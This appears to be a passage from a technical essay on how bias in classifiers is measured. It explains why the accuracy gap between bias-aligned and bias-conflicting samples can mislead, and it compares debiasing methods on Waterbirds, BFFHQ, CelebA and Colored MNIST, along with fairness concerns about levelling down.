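Even a reference network trained on balanced data may use the bias attribute. Khani and Liang prove this for linear regression with fewer training examples than features. The solution with the smallest weights can give weight to a spurious feature that is unrelated to the target in the training data, because the feature helps fit those particular examples. If the reference network relies on the background like this, subtracting its gap removes some of the reliance that the correction is meant to isolate.

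## When the gap is small but the bias is still used

A network can have a small accuracy gap and still use the bias attribute. A network that recognises most birds rarely relies on the background, so its gap can be small even if it uses the background almost every time it fails to recognise the bird.

### Better recognition with the same habit

A simple model separates how often a network recognises the target from what it does otherwise. Suppose it recognises the target with probability k, in aligned and conflicting images alike. When it fails, it follows the bias attribute with probability b and guesses the rest of the time. Following the bias gives the right answer on an aligned image and the wrong one on a conflicting image. With two classes, a guess is right half the time, so

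A = k + (1 − k) × [b + ½ (1 − b)]

C = k + (1 − k) × ½ (1 − b)

G = A − C = (1 − k)b.

The guesses cancel in the subtraction, so the formula for G holds for any number of classes.

If a network has b = 0.8 and k = 0.5, its aligned accuracy is 95%, its conflicting accuracy is 55%, and the gap is 40 points. If a second network has the same b but k = 0.9, its accuracies are 99% and 91%, and the gap is 8 points. The gap is smaller because the second network fails to recognise the bird a fifth as often. When it does fail, it follows the background just as often as the first.

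With two classes, the two accuracies are enough to recover both quantities:

k = A + C − 1

b = (A − C) / (2 − A − C).

The second formula divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same mean accuracy. At a mean accuracy of 95%, the gap cannot exceed 10 points, so a gap of 8 points is 80% of the maximum.

Psychologists use almost the same calculation, called process dissociation, to study people. In a weapon identification task, participants see a Black or white face and then decide whether an object is a gun or a tool. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* defines "controlled processing" as accuracy when the stereotype and the object agree, minus the error rate when they disagree, which is A − (1 − C), or k. "Automatic processing" is the error rate when they disagree, divided by 1 − k. In the model above, automatic processing equals (1 +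 b)/2 because it includes guesses that happen to match the bias. Its value is 0.9 for both example networks. *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* credits the procedure to Jacoby and describes how Payne used it to trace participants' errors to automatic associations between Black men and handguns.

Published results show that the gap and b can move in opposite directions. One example is the BG-gap in *Noise or Signal*, the drop in accuracy from own-class to random backgrounds. A random background points to the right class no more often than a guess does, so b is the BG-gap divided by the error rate on random backgrounds. For the least and most accurate of five networks trained on the same nine classes, this gives:

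| | Least accurate | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original photographs | 86.7% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy with own-class background | 76.2% | 91.0% |
| Accuracy with random background | 54.2% | 78.0% |
| Difference between the two backgrounds | 22.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Accuracy on the background alone | 41.5% | 45.7% |
| Estimated k | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Estimated b | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The more accurate network has a much smaller gap, but it is better at predicting the class from the background alone, and its estimated b is higher. Across the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, b ranges from 0.25 to 0.37, with no steady trend as accuracy rises.

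Whether a fall from 40 to 8 points counts as less bias depends on what the score is for. It does if the score should reflect the harm done on images like those in the test set, since the bias causes fewer errors. Parrish and colleagues take this view when scoring BBQ's ambiguous passages, where the right answer is "unknown". They multiply the lean towards stereotyped answers by the error rate, because a biased answer does more harm if it occurs more often. The result has the same form as (1 − k)b. A model that answers "unknown" 90% of the time and picks the stereotyped person in 90% of the other cases has a lean of 0.8 and a score of 0.08. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a Filipino version of the test, still uses this scaling.

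The gap G on one test set does not reliably predict how a network will behave on other images. The network with k = 0.9 and b = 0.8 has a gap of 8 points, and so does one with k = 0.6 and b = 0.2. In fog so thick that neither network can recognise a bird, their gaps would be 80 and 20 points. A developer who expects photographs to be worse in use than in testing should therefore look at b as well as G.

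*Noise or Signal* notes that people also use context when an object is blurred, so relying on the background is not always a fault. However, it also reports that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a standard network assign the picture to the background's class. That figure comes from a deliberate search for misleading backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to ordinary photographs, but it shows how much a background can influence a network with a modest average gap.

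The model is crude, since a real network may use both bird and background on every image instead of using the background only when it fails to recognise the bird. The estimate of b also assumes that aligned and conflicting images are equally hard, and when accuracy is very high it depends on a few errors.

### Differences that cancel

A gap can be zero even though accuracy varies greatly with the bias attribute. Suppose a network classifies faces as young or old, with gender as the bias attribute, and its test results are:

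| Face | Kind of sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman | Aligned | 55% |
| Old man | Aligned | 95% |
| Old woman | Conflicting | 55% |
| Young man | Conflicting | 95% |

When each combination of class and gender has the same number of test samples, accuracy is 75% on both aligned and conflicting samples. The gap is therefore zero, even though accuracy is 95% for men and 55% for women.

The gap is zero because the network labels women "young" as often as men, half the time in each case. Among young faces, it gives women that label 40 percentage points less often than men, and among old faces, 40 points more often. The first difference lowers G and the second raises it by the same amount. Worst-group accuracy, at 55%, would reveal that the network is less accurate on women. None of these figures shows the cause, and the photographs of women might be harder to judge.

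Cancellation can also happen between individual test items. In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) study this in coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. They took fiction passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people of the same gender, and made three more versions of each passage. One version swaps the names within each gender, and the other two swap the roles of men and women. The dataset has 1,002 of these groups of four, each with two masculine and two feminine versions.

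Suppose a model resolves both masculine versions correctly and both feminine versions wrongly in one group, then does the reverse in another group. Its accuracy is 50% for each gender, so the difference is zero, even though changing the gender changed the result every time. This difference compares genders rather than aligned and conflicting samples, but averaging can hide item-by-item changes in either comparison.

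Xie and colleagues therefore count how often the model is right on one version and wrong on another. They do this for pairs of versions that differ in gender and for pairs of the same gender, then subtract:

ΔI = inconsistency across genders − inconsistency within genders.

A model may change its answer when only the names change, so ΔI is the inconsistency across genders minus the inconsistency within them. In the example with two groups, these are 100% and zero, so ΔI is 100 points.

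For the language model BERT-large, accuracy was 72.60% on masculine versions and 72.11% on feminine ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Inconsistency was 12.57% across genders and 10.28% within them, and the difference, ΔI, was a significant 2.30 points after rounding. Most of the inconsistency came from the names, and the effect of gender was small but larger than one would infer from the accuracy difference.

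The two measures can also give different results for a debiasing method. One method added copies of the training texts with gendered words swapped and names replaced by placeholders. For SpanBERT-large, a related model, this cut the accuracy difference from 1.85 points to 0.35, which was not significant. ΔI fell only from 1.50 to 1.45 and remained significant. A low ΔI doesn't guarantee that a model is unbiased either, as Xie and colleagues warn that a model may be biased even if their dataset detects little or no bias.

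### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

When there are more than two classes, a network can be equally accurate on two groups but make different mistakes on each. *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two hypothetical occupation classifiers. Both recognise 77% of the doctors, and neither is noticeably more accurate for one gender. The first makes similar mistakes for men and women, while the second tends to mistake female doctors for nurses and male doctors for surgeons. Measures based only on accuracy cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

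Their measure, SkewSize, starts with a separate calculation for each true class. For doctors, they count how often the network predicts each occupation for men and for women, and compare these counts with what they would be if gender made no difference. The chi-squared statistic adds up the discrepancies:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

They convert it into Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

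V = √[χ² / (N × DF)].

N is the number of samples. In the standard form of Cramér's V, DF is one less than the smaller dimension of the table of counts, so it is 1 for a bias attribute with two values.

Suppose a network classifies 100 male and 100 female doctors and gets 77 of each right. It calls the other 23 men surgeons and the other 23 women nurses. The correct predictions contribute nothing to χ², since they are equally common for both genders. If gender made no difference, we would expect 11.5 men and 11.5 women in each of the two wrong occupations. The differences from these expected counts give a χ² of 46, so V is √(46/200), or about 0.48. V would be zero if each wrong occupation were equally common for men and women.

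In this example, V equals the square root of the error rate, which is the highest value it can reach when both groups have the same accuracy. At an error rate of 2%, V could not exceed about 0.14, however stereotyped the errors were. Like the accuracy gap, V therefore falls as recognition improves, even if the remaining errors come from the same bias.

The last step combines the values of V for all classes into one number, their skewness:

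SkewSize = Σ (V_i − V̄)³ / [Σ (V_i − V̄)²]^(3/2).

Here V_i is the value for class i and V̄ is the average. A high SkewSize is meant to indicate that most classes have a weak association and only a few a strong one. But skewness depends only on the shape of the distribution. A network with class values of 0, 0 and 0.1 has the same SkewSize as one with values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, although the second is far more biased. The values for individual classes are therefore safer to interpret than SkewSize.

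Albuquerque and colleagues applied the measure to BLIP-2, a family of models that answer questions about images. They generated pictures of men and women in various occupations and asked the models to name each person's occupation. One version recognised 80.2% of the writers, and its accuracy for the gender it recognised less often was only 0.6 percentage points below its overall accuracy. V was nevertheless 0.263, a small effect by their own scale, so the wrong answers differed between men and women. The image generator may also have drawn male and female writers differently, and the measure doesn't identify what caused the association between gender and answers.

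A similar pattern appeared with backgrounds. An ImageNet classifier was about as accurate on generated pictures of socks on a road as on those of blue socks, but its most common errors differed between the two sets. Those errors suggested that it associated roads with running shoes.

A bias can affect which wrong class a network predicts without changing its accuracy. This cannot happen in a two-class task such as Waterbirds, where a misclassified waterbird can only be labelled a landbird. Colored MNIST has ten classes, so its errors can be checked for this effect. If a network misreads a 3 that has the colour usually given to 7s, a prediction of "7" suggests that it used the colour, while a prediction of "8" more likely reflects the shape.

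### A second bias attribute

The gap describes only the attribute used to split the test set. For example, a network could classify the cars in UrbanCars entirely by the object beside them. In a test set with equally many images for every combination of car, background and object, the object matches the car's class in half the images with a usual background and half of those with an unusual one, so the gap for background is zero. Splitting the same images by object gives a gap of 100 points.

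Real classifiers show a milder version of the problem. Mertia and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features (the numbers CLIP uses to represent an image). Its lowest accuracy was 68.55% on cars with an unusual background, 65.32% on cars with an unusual object, and 38.71% on cars with both, so testing only one attribute would have missed the worst failures.

Mertia and colleagues tried to remove the biases with a method called PRISM, but it lowered accuracy. PRISM asks a language model to suggest likely bias attributes from the class names, generates descriptions that combine classes with these attributes, and uses the descriptions to learn how to remove the attributes from CLIP's features. A linear classifier trained on the treated features had a worst-group accuracy of 3.23%, against 38.71% for one trained on the untreated features. These percentages are consistent with a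 group of 62 cars, of which the classifiers would have got 2 and 24 right, respectively. Overall accuracy also fell, from 81.18% to 61.49%, so the loss on rare groups did not come with higher accuracy elsewhere.

One possible explanation was that the language model had suggested the wrong attributes. Cars do tend to appear in typical surroundings, but the second object in UrbanCars images was pasted in, and general knowledge gives little reason to suspect it. Mertia and colleagues tested this explanation by giving PRISM expert-written descriptions of both attributes. Worst-group accuracy rose to 17.74%, still less than half the untreated figure, so wrong suggestions were only part of the problem.

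For the rest, they suggest that the two attributes overlap in CLIP's features. Each attribute corresponds roughly to a direction in feature space, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Removing one direction therefore leaves part of the other, and the classifier can rely more heavily on what remains. This is the "whac-a-mole" effect that UrbanCars was designed to expose.

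The overlap was measured, but its role in the failure is inferred. Mertia and colleagues also argue that removing several directions can destroy information about the cars. That loss alone would push a classifier towards guessing, which would get about half the answers right in each group. An accuracy of 3.23% suggests instead that the classifier followed the misleading background and object, though a strong preference for one class could contribute.

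The result also depends on how the features are turned into predictions. When Mertia and colleagues compared images with written class descriptions, without training a linear classifier, untreated CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 0.00%. Four of the five existing debiasing methods they tested improved on that, and two reached about 60%. PRISM reached only 1.61%, or 30.65% with the expert descriptions. A new classifier trained on biased data can learn any bias that a debiasing method left in the features.

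### Measures to report with the gap

One can look for remaining reliance on the bias by correlating a model's predictions with those of a model that sees only the hypothesis, as Asael and colleagues do. On SNLI, the correlation was 0.271 for an ordinary classifier and −0.025 for their debiased model, which was much less accurate. Further training to predict the label raised the debiased model's accuracy to 86.30%, but some reliance returned, with the correlation rising to 0.09. Its accuracy on the hard subset was then 4.09 points below its accuracy on the whole test set, compared with a drop of 9.74 points for the ordinary classifier.

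In these experiments, the correlation and the drop in accuracy largely agreed. With two classes and equal cells, they must be closely related. If p is the share of images that a network labels positive, the correlation between its predictions and those of the bias rule g_b is

G / [2√(p(1 − p))],

with G written as a fraction. If the network uses both labels equally often, the correlation is exactly G. It therefore adds nothing to the gap for Waterbirds-like tests, and better recognition shrinks it in the same way. It is more useful for text, where a trained bias-only model can pick up many small cues that no single attribute captures. Since an accurate model and a bias-only model may agree simply because both are right, it is best to calculate the correlation separately for each true label.

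Signed differences are more informative than absolute ones. In the example of young and old faces, reporting +40 and −40 points for the two classes shows both that gender matters and why the gap is zero. Absolute values would show only that gender matters. The sign can also reveal that a network favours the reverse of the usual pairing, which some debiasing methods may cause.

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) remove the direction associated with an attribute from a network's features and measure how much accuracy drops in each of two groups. A positive drop suggests that the removed component was helping, and a negative drop suggests that it was interfering, but they conclude that neither sign isolates the attribute's effect. For example, if most blond people in the data are women, the direction that separates men from women also carries information about hair colour, so removing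 it can affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to gender. Their published plot shows only the absolute difference between the two drops, so readers cannot tell from it whether the removed component helped or interfered. That difference reached 55.5 points for one debiasing method on CelebA.

Deng and colleagues also replaced the final layer of a network debiased with Group DRO, which trains for the worst group. Before the change, the network's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.3%, so its gap was at most 13.7 points. They froze the other layers and trained a new final layer on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got by doing this with an ordinary network. A separate classifier could still identify gender from the debiased network's features 92.5% of the time.

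Gender information in a network's features matters to anyone who plans to reuse those features for another classifier. It does not prove that the original final layer used gender, because a network can represent an attribute without basing its predictions on it.

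## How mean accuracy and the gap can rank methods differently

Mean accuracy M and the gap G carry the same information as the bias-aligned accuracy A and the bias-conflicting accuracy C, since A = M + G/2 and C = M − G/2. M alone only limits the size of the gap to at most twice the smaller of M and 100 − M, so one method can have the higher mean while another has the smaller gap.

If a debiasing method changes the two accuracies by ΔA and ΔC, then

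ΔM = ½ (ΔA + ΔC)

ΔG = ΔA − ΔC.

Suppose the gap is positive and stays positive. The mean rises and the gap narrows only if C rises by more than A changes in either direction. If A falls by more than C changes, the gap still narrows, but the mean falls too. These invented numbers show the possibilities:

| Change | A | C | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95 | 55 | 75 | 40 |
| C rises more than A falls | 90 | 75 | 82.5 | 15 |
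| A falls more than C rises | 75 | 60 | 67.5 | 15 |
| A rises more than C rises | 99 | 57 | 78 | 42 |
| C falls more than A falls | 93 | 45 | 69 | 48 |
| A falls to the level of C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same gap, but their means differ by 15 points. The last row is an extreme case that Plumb and colleagues describe, in which a method makes a network worse on the images it handles well until it is equally bad on all of them. This reduces the gap to zero but lowers the mean. They note that debiasing methods generally give up some accuracy where the bias helps to gain accuracy elsewhere, so the effect on the mean depends on how large the loss and gain are.

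Their own experiments include both outcomes. In one experiment, a classifier trying to tell photographs of runways from those of streets relied on aeroplanes. Their method raised average precision, a score that combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, from 48.9 to 83.2 on a balanced mix of images. It also cut the average recall and hallucination gaps by 82.1% and 75.5%, respectively.

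In the skin lesion task, the two kinds of score ranked the methods differently. Feature Splitting, an earlier method that reserves half of a network's features for objects in their usual context and half for objects outside it, cut the two gaps by 31.3% and 61.0%. A version of Plumb and colleagues' method cut them by only 20.5% and 39.0%. Yet average precision on the balanced mix rose from 71.0 to 76.4 with their method and fell to 68.0 with Feature Splitting. Plumb and colleagues judged that Feature Splitting's lower performance outweighed its smaller gaps. The fall of 3 points is within the variation between trials, so it is safer to conclude only that Feature Splitting narrowed the gaps without improving performance.

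### A smaller gap with more errors on both subsets

Lee and colleagues compared a vanilla network with eight debiasing methods and published unbiased accuracy U and conflicting accuracy C for each. The BFFHQ test set has 1,000 aligned and 1,000 conflicting faces, so U equals M, and aligned accuracy is 2U − C. For the vanilla network trained with a conflicting share of 20%, that gives 2 × 95.47 − 92.92 = 98.02%. The same calculation for four of the debiasing methods gives:

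| Method | How it works | A | C | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Ordinary training | 98.02 | 92.92 | 95.47 | 5.10 |
| ReBias | Makes the network's features independent of those of a network that sees only small patches | 98.42 | 94.44 | 96.43 | 3.98 |
| DisEnt | Swaps target and bias features between images inside the network | 92.76 | 89.32 | 91.04 | 3.44 |
| LfF | Gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network finds hard | 85.82 | 81.36 | 83.59 | 4.46 |
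| BiasEnsemble | Makes the deliberately biased network in methods such as LfF more biased | 88.72 | 90.48 | 89.60 | −1.76 |

The other four methods had mean accuracies within 0.3 points of the vanilla network's and gaps between 4.3 and 5.0 points. The vanilla network therefore ranks last of the nine by the size of the gap but shares fourth place by mean accuracy.

LfF, the method from *Learning from Failure*, has a smaller gap than the vanilla network but is less accurate on both aligned and conflicting faces. It misclassifies about 142 of the 1,000 aligned faces, compared with 20 for the vanilla network, and 186 of the conflicting faces, compared with 71. The gaps differ by only 0.64 points, which is too little to show that LfF reduced the gap. LfF's mean accuracy is 12 points lower than the vanilla network's, a difference much larger than the variation between runs.

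Lee and colleagues find it surprising that LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble lost accuracy on conflicting faces, because all three methods emphasise conflicting samples during training. One possible reason is that LfF gives little weight to images the biased network classifies easily. When those images make up most of the training set, the debiased network has much less to learn from.

LfF may still have reduced reliance on gender. In the two-class model used earlier for small gaps, k is the share of images on which a network recognises the target, and b is how often it follows the bias on the rest. The estimated values are k = 0.91 and b = 0.56 for the vanilla network, and k = 0.67 and b = 0.14 for LfF. By these estimates, LfF followed gender much less often when it failed to recognise age, but it failed so much more often that the gap hardly changed.

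ReBias is the clear success in the table because it beats the vanilla network on both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting faces. But BiasEnsemble and DisEnt have smaller gaps, so ReBias would rank third by gap alone.

On Waterbirds, again with a conflicting share of 20%, LfF had the highest conflicting accuracy of the nine methods (72.04%) and the smallest gap (1.80 points), but the lowest mean (72.94%). The vanilla network had a conflicting accuracy of 69.47%, a gap of 19.5 points and a mean of 79.23%. Compared with the vanilla network, LfF gained 2.6 points on conflicting images and lost 15.2 on aligned ones, so it lost almost six points for every point it gained.

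Mean accuracy and the gap also rank methods differently in the paper that introduced LfF. Nam and colleagues trained networks to detect heavy make-up in CelebA photographs, with gender as the bias attribute. LfF had the higher mean accuracy, 66.20% against 64.88% for Group DRO. Group DRO had the higher accuracy on bias-conflicting samples, 50.24% against 45.48%, and the smaller gap, about 29 percentage points against 41. Nam and colleagues explain that Group DRO aims to maximize worst-group accuracy rather than overall accuracy on unbiased data.

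### Over-correction and negative gaps

A debiasing method can over-correct by giving conflicting samples so much weight that the network uses the bias attribute in reverse. In the version of Waterbirds with a conflicting share of 5%, the training set has 4,555 aligned and 240 conflicting images. If each conflicting image counts 19 times, the two kinds have about the same total weight, and the background gives no information about the class. If each counts 40 times, the conflicting images have 68% of the weight, and the best guess from the background alone is the class that doesn't usually appear with it.

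With a conflicting share of 20%, the balance point is a factor of only 4, so a weighting that suits strongly biased data can over-correct on mildly biased data. Plumb and colleagues aim for the balance point, and no further, when they add edited images to the training data. Going past it would invert the correlation, which would penalise a network for using the bias attribute instead of just removing the benefit of using it.

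LfF appears to have over-corrected on Waterbirds with a conflicting share of 2%. Lee and colleagues' figures imply an aligned accuracy of 56.48% and a conflicting accuracy of 75.68%, a gap of −19.2 points. LfF more than halved the vanilla network's absolute gap of 42.8 points, but its mean accuracy was lower, at 66.08% compared with 68.87%, and it did little better than guessing on aligned images.

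A small negative gap is weaker evidence of over-correction. BiasEnsemble's gap of −1.76 points on BFFHQ corresponds to about 18 faces in a thousand, and could come from chance or from slightly harder aligned faces. A negative gap is stronger evidence when aligned accuracy in a two-class task falls well below 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

Seo and colleagues report such a case. They trained networks on a version of Waterbirds with no conflicting images at all. Four debiasing methods matter here:

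- SoftCon trains the network to group images by class, with more emphasis on those that a biased network's features suggest are conflicting.
- LfF works as described above.
- SelecMix trains the network on blends of pairs of images.
- BiasEdit uses a vision-language model to find the bias attribute and an image editor to create conflicting images, such as a waterbird moved to a forest.

These are the results at the training checkpoint with the highest conflicting accuracy on the test set, a choice that favours networks with low or negative gaps:

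| Method | A | C | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 93.66 | 34.17 | 63.92 | 59.49 |
| SoftCon | 94.06 | 33.00 | 63.53 | 61.06 |
| LfF | 63.64 | 71.58 | 67.61 | −7.94 |
| SelecMix | 27.94 | 83.71 | 55.83 | −55.77 |
| BiasEdit | 83.07 | 69.03 | 76.05 | 14.04 |

Even among all nine methods in the study, a different method ranks first on each of three scores. SelecMix has the highest accuracy on bias-conflicting samples, LfF has the smallest absolute gap, and BiasEdit has the highest mean accuracy.

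SelecMix gets 72% of the aligned images wrong, so it has not succeeded at recognising birds. It seems to use the background almost as much as the vanilla network does, but in reverse. If a study ranked methods by signed gap, with lower as better, SelecMix would come first. By absolute gap, it would look only slightly better than the vanilla network.

BiasEdit uses captioning and editing models that had already learned about birds and backgrounds from other data, an advantage the other methods in the table lacked. This matters for judging whether its training method is better, but not for comparing the accuracies of the finished networks.

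### How the mix of images decides the winner

The mean gives aligned and conflicting images equal weight. In use, the mix may be quite different. If a share w of the images is aligned, accuracy is

wA + (1 − w)C = C + wG.

Plotted against w, this is a straight line that starts at C and has slope G. Two methods with conflicting accuracies C₁ and C₂ and gaps G₁ and G₂ are equally accurate where

w = (C₂ − C₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

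The lines cross between 0 and 1 only if one method is more accurate on aligned images and the other is more accurate on conflicting ones. For the vanilla network and LfF on BFFHQ, the formula gives w = −18, which is outside that range. The vanilla network is more accurate for any mix of the two kinds of image, despite its larger gap.

For BiasEdit and SelecMix on Waterbirds,

w = (83.71 − 69.03) / (14.04 + 55.77) = 0.21.

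SelecMix is more accurate than BiasEdit when less than 21% of the images are aligned. BiasEdit is the most accurate method from there until the aligned share reaches about 77%. Above that, SoftCon is slightly more accurate than the vanilla network, and both are more accurate than BiasEdit. LfF has the smallest absolute gap but is not the most accurate method at any aligned share.

Plumb and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting to estimate performance on new mixes of images. The reweighting assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same when the mix changes. If the photographs a model encounters in use are also darker or blurrier than the test photographs, the crossing points will move.

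On Nam and colleagues' make-up task, LfF and Group DRO are equally accurate when 39% of the images are aligned. LfF is more accurate above that share, so it has the higher equal-weight mean, which treats 50% of the images as aligned. Group DRO would be the better choice for a developer who expected only 30% of the images to be aligned.

The choice of weights matters even more with ten classes. In Colored MNIST, only a tenth of an unbiased test set is aligned, so unbiased accuracy U is C + 0.1G, while the mean M is C + 0.5G. Seo and colleagues report M. Their vanilla network, trained without any conflicting digits, had an aligned accuracy of 99.96% and a conflicting accuracy of 0.56%, so M was 50.26%. U would be about 10.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The network can hardly recognise a digit without its usual colour, yet the mean could be read as showing that it learned half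 the task.

Mixing up the two averages can reverse a comparison. The vanilla network of Lee and colleagues, trained with a conflicting share of 0.5%, had a U of 34.61%. Comparing this with the 50.26% above would wrongly suggest that adding conflicting digits to the training data reduced accuracy. When both networks are scored with the same average, the one trained with some conflicting digits is better, by 34.61% to 10.5% on one average and 63.5% to 50.26% on the other. The shortcut A = 2U − C also fails here, giving an aligned accuracy of 42% for Lee and colleagues' network when the true figure is almost 100%.

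Unbiased accuracy and the equal-weight mean can rank methods differently even within one study. On Colored MNIST with a conflicting share of 5%, Nam and colleagues report that LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 77.63% to 85.39% and conflicting accuracy from 75.17% to 85.77%. The gap was 24.6 points for the vanilla network and −3.8 for LfF, so aligned accuracy fell from about 99.8% to 82.0% and the equal-weight mean fell from 87.5% to 83.9%. LfF is more accurate than the vanilla network only when less than 37% of the digits have their usual colour.

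In terms of M and G, the harmonic mean that Lee and colleagues use to choose training settings, 2AC/(A + C), is

M − G² / (4M).

The harmonic mean of the two accuracies equals their ordinary mean minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap, so positive and negative gaps count alike. On Waterbirds with a conflicting share of 0.5%, the vanilla network has a higher mean than LfF (64.18% against 59.80%) but a larger gap (54.0 points against 7.6). LfF therefore has the higher harmonic mean, 59.6 against 52.8. With a conflicting share of 20%, the vanilla network's gap of 19.5 points lowers its score by only 1.2 points, and it still ranks above LfF.

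The harmonic mean is low for a network that does very well on one kind of image and very badly on the other. However, its formula fixes the size of the penalty, regardless of how much a gap matters in a given application. The weight w, by contrast, has a concrete meaning because it is the share of aligned images that a developer expects.

### Equal performance and levelling down

A small gap can be worth having even if accuracy is somewhat lower. Plumb and colleagues point out that a network with smaller gaps is more robust when the mix of images changes. Under the formula C + wG, accuracy falls by a tenth of the gap if the aligned share falls by 10 percentage points. On Waterbirds with a conflicting share of 20%, LfF's accuracy would range from 72.0% to 73.8% depending on the mix, and the vanilla network's from 69.5% to 89.0%. LfF is more robust, but the vanilla network is more accurate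 on every mix with more than 14.5% aligned images.

Fairness is another reason, because when the groups are made up of people, a gap means the model is wrong more often for some of them. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, accept that differences between groups are a useful warning sign. They object to using those differences to decide which model to deploy, because that can lead to levelling down, which makes a better-served group worse off just to bring its results closer to another group's.

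Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can first relabel some uncertain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this raises recall for Black patients from 60% to 70%, that recall for white patients is 80%, and that relabelling more Black patients as "high risk" would cause too many false alarms. The developers could still close the gap by relabelling some white patients as "low risk" until their recall is also 70%. The system would then miss ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

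Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this outcome follows from looking for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to equalise two groups is to change such predictions in both, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Bringing the worse-served group up to the other group's original rate would mean changing predictions the model is more confident about, which would reduce accuracy more.

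They ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In the results they show, the methods reached parity by improving the disadvantaged group's results and lowering the advantaged group's. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues' analysis of fairness methods in computer vision, in which most methods narrowed the difference in recall by lowering average recall for every group. Reporting only the difference between groups hides such losses, as the gap does for LfF on BFFHQ.

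A text-classification experiment shows the same problem. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, trained classifiers to predict which of 28 professions a person has from a short online biography. Their gap is between women and men, not between aligned and conflicting samples. For each profession, they take the difference between the true-positive rates for the two genders. They then square the differences, average them and take the square root. Average results over five runs were:

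| Method | Accuracy | Gender gap | True-positive rate, women | True-positive rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 79.89 | 15.65 | 80.58 | 78.70 |
| Equality of opportunity (aims for equal true-positive rates) | 72.81 | 11.98 | 73.35 | 71.41 |
| Iterative nullspace projection (removes gender information from the text features) | 78.14 | 12.11 | 78.90 | 76.77 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation (adds texts with gendered words swapped) | 79.79 | 14.15 | 80.56 | 78.51 |
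| Decoupled classifiers (one for each gender) | 79.87 | 15.61 | 80.57 | 78.67 |

The original gap is much larger than the difference between the two overall rates because some professions favour women and others favour men, and squaring stops these differences from cancelling.

All four methods narrowed the gap and lowered the true-positive rate for both women and men. The last two lowered it by at most 0.19 points, too little to matter much. The equality-of-opportunity method lowered it by more than 7 points for both genders, while nullspace projection narrowed the gap nearly as much and lowered the rate by less than 2 points. This suggests that much of the larger loss was unnecessary, although the two methods worked with differently encoded text. Although the gender gap narrowed on average, it widened in 39% of professions with the equality-of-opportunity method and in 14% with nullspace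 projection.

Zhu and colleagues propose that a debiasing method should shrink the gap substantially without lowering the performance of the group that started out worse. A stricter version also requires that the other group's performance not fall. If we apply these conditions to aligned and conflicting images instead of genders, LfF fails on BFFHQ with a conflicting share of 20%, because conflicting accuracy falls. On Waterbirds with the same share, it meets the basic conditions but not the stricter one. ReBias on BFFHQ is more accurate on both aligned and conflicting faces, but whether its reduction in the gap from 5.10 to 3.98 points is "substantial" is a matter of judgement.

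A network can be expected to lose some aligned accuracy when it stops using a bias attribute that gave it correct answers. The objection of Mittelstadt and colleagues applies only to losses that don't help the worse-served group. The two-class model can roughly separate these losses from the expected ones. In this model, the mean equals (1 + k)/2 regardless of b. If a network guesses instead of following the background, it loses as much accuracy on aligned images as it gains on conflicting ones, so the gap closes and the mean stays the same.

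For the vanilla network on Waterbirds with a conflicting share of 20%, that would give 79.2% accuracy on both kinds of image. LfF scored 73.8% on aligned images and 72.0% on conflicting ones, so by this estimate it lost about 6 points more mean accuracy than was needed to remove the reliance on the background.

What the samples represent also affects how serious a loss of accuracy is. A classifier that becomes worse at recognising waterbirds over water is less useful, but it doesn't treat any group of people unfairly. In BFFHQ, the aligned samples are photos of young women and old men, who could reasonably object to being misclassified more often to reduce the gap.

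The argument for lowering the better rate is stronger when people compete with each other. If a classifier shows a job advertisement to more of the qualified men than of the qualified women, the men have an advantage for the same job, and showing it to fewer men reduces that advantage. In cancer screening, missing one patient's cancer does not improve another patient's chances.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of equalising rates. In the Waterbirds results of Seo and colleagues, a minimum accuracy of 65% on both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images would leave only BiasEdit. A minimum of 60% would also admit LfF, and one of 70% would exclude every method. The ranking therefore depends on the chosen minimum, which someone has to justify for each application.

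### Judging by conflicting accuracy alone

Some researchers look only at conflicting accuracy, C. They argue that high aligned accuracy is poor evidence that a network has learned the target, because the network can get aligned images right by using the bias, which doesn't help on conflicting images. If all the methods have nearly the same aligned accuracy, as often happens when it is close to 100%, any gain in C reduces the gap by the same amount and raises the mean by half as much, so the choice of score doesn't change the ranking.

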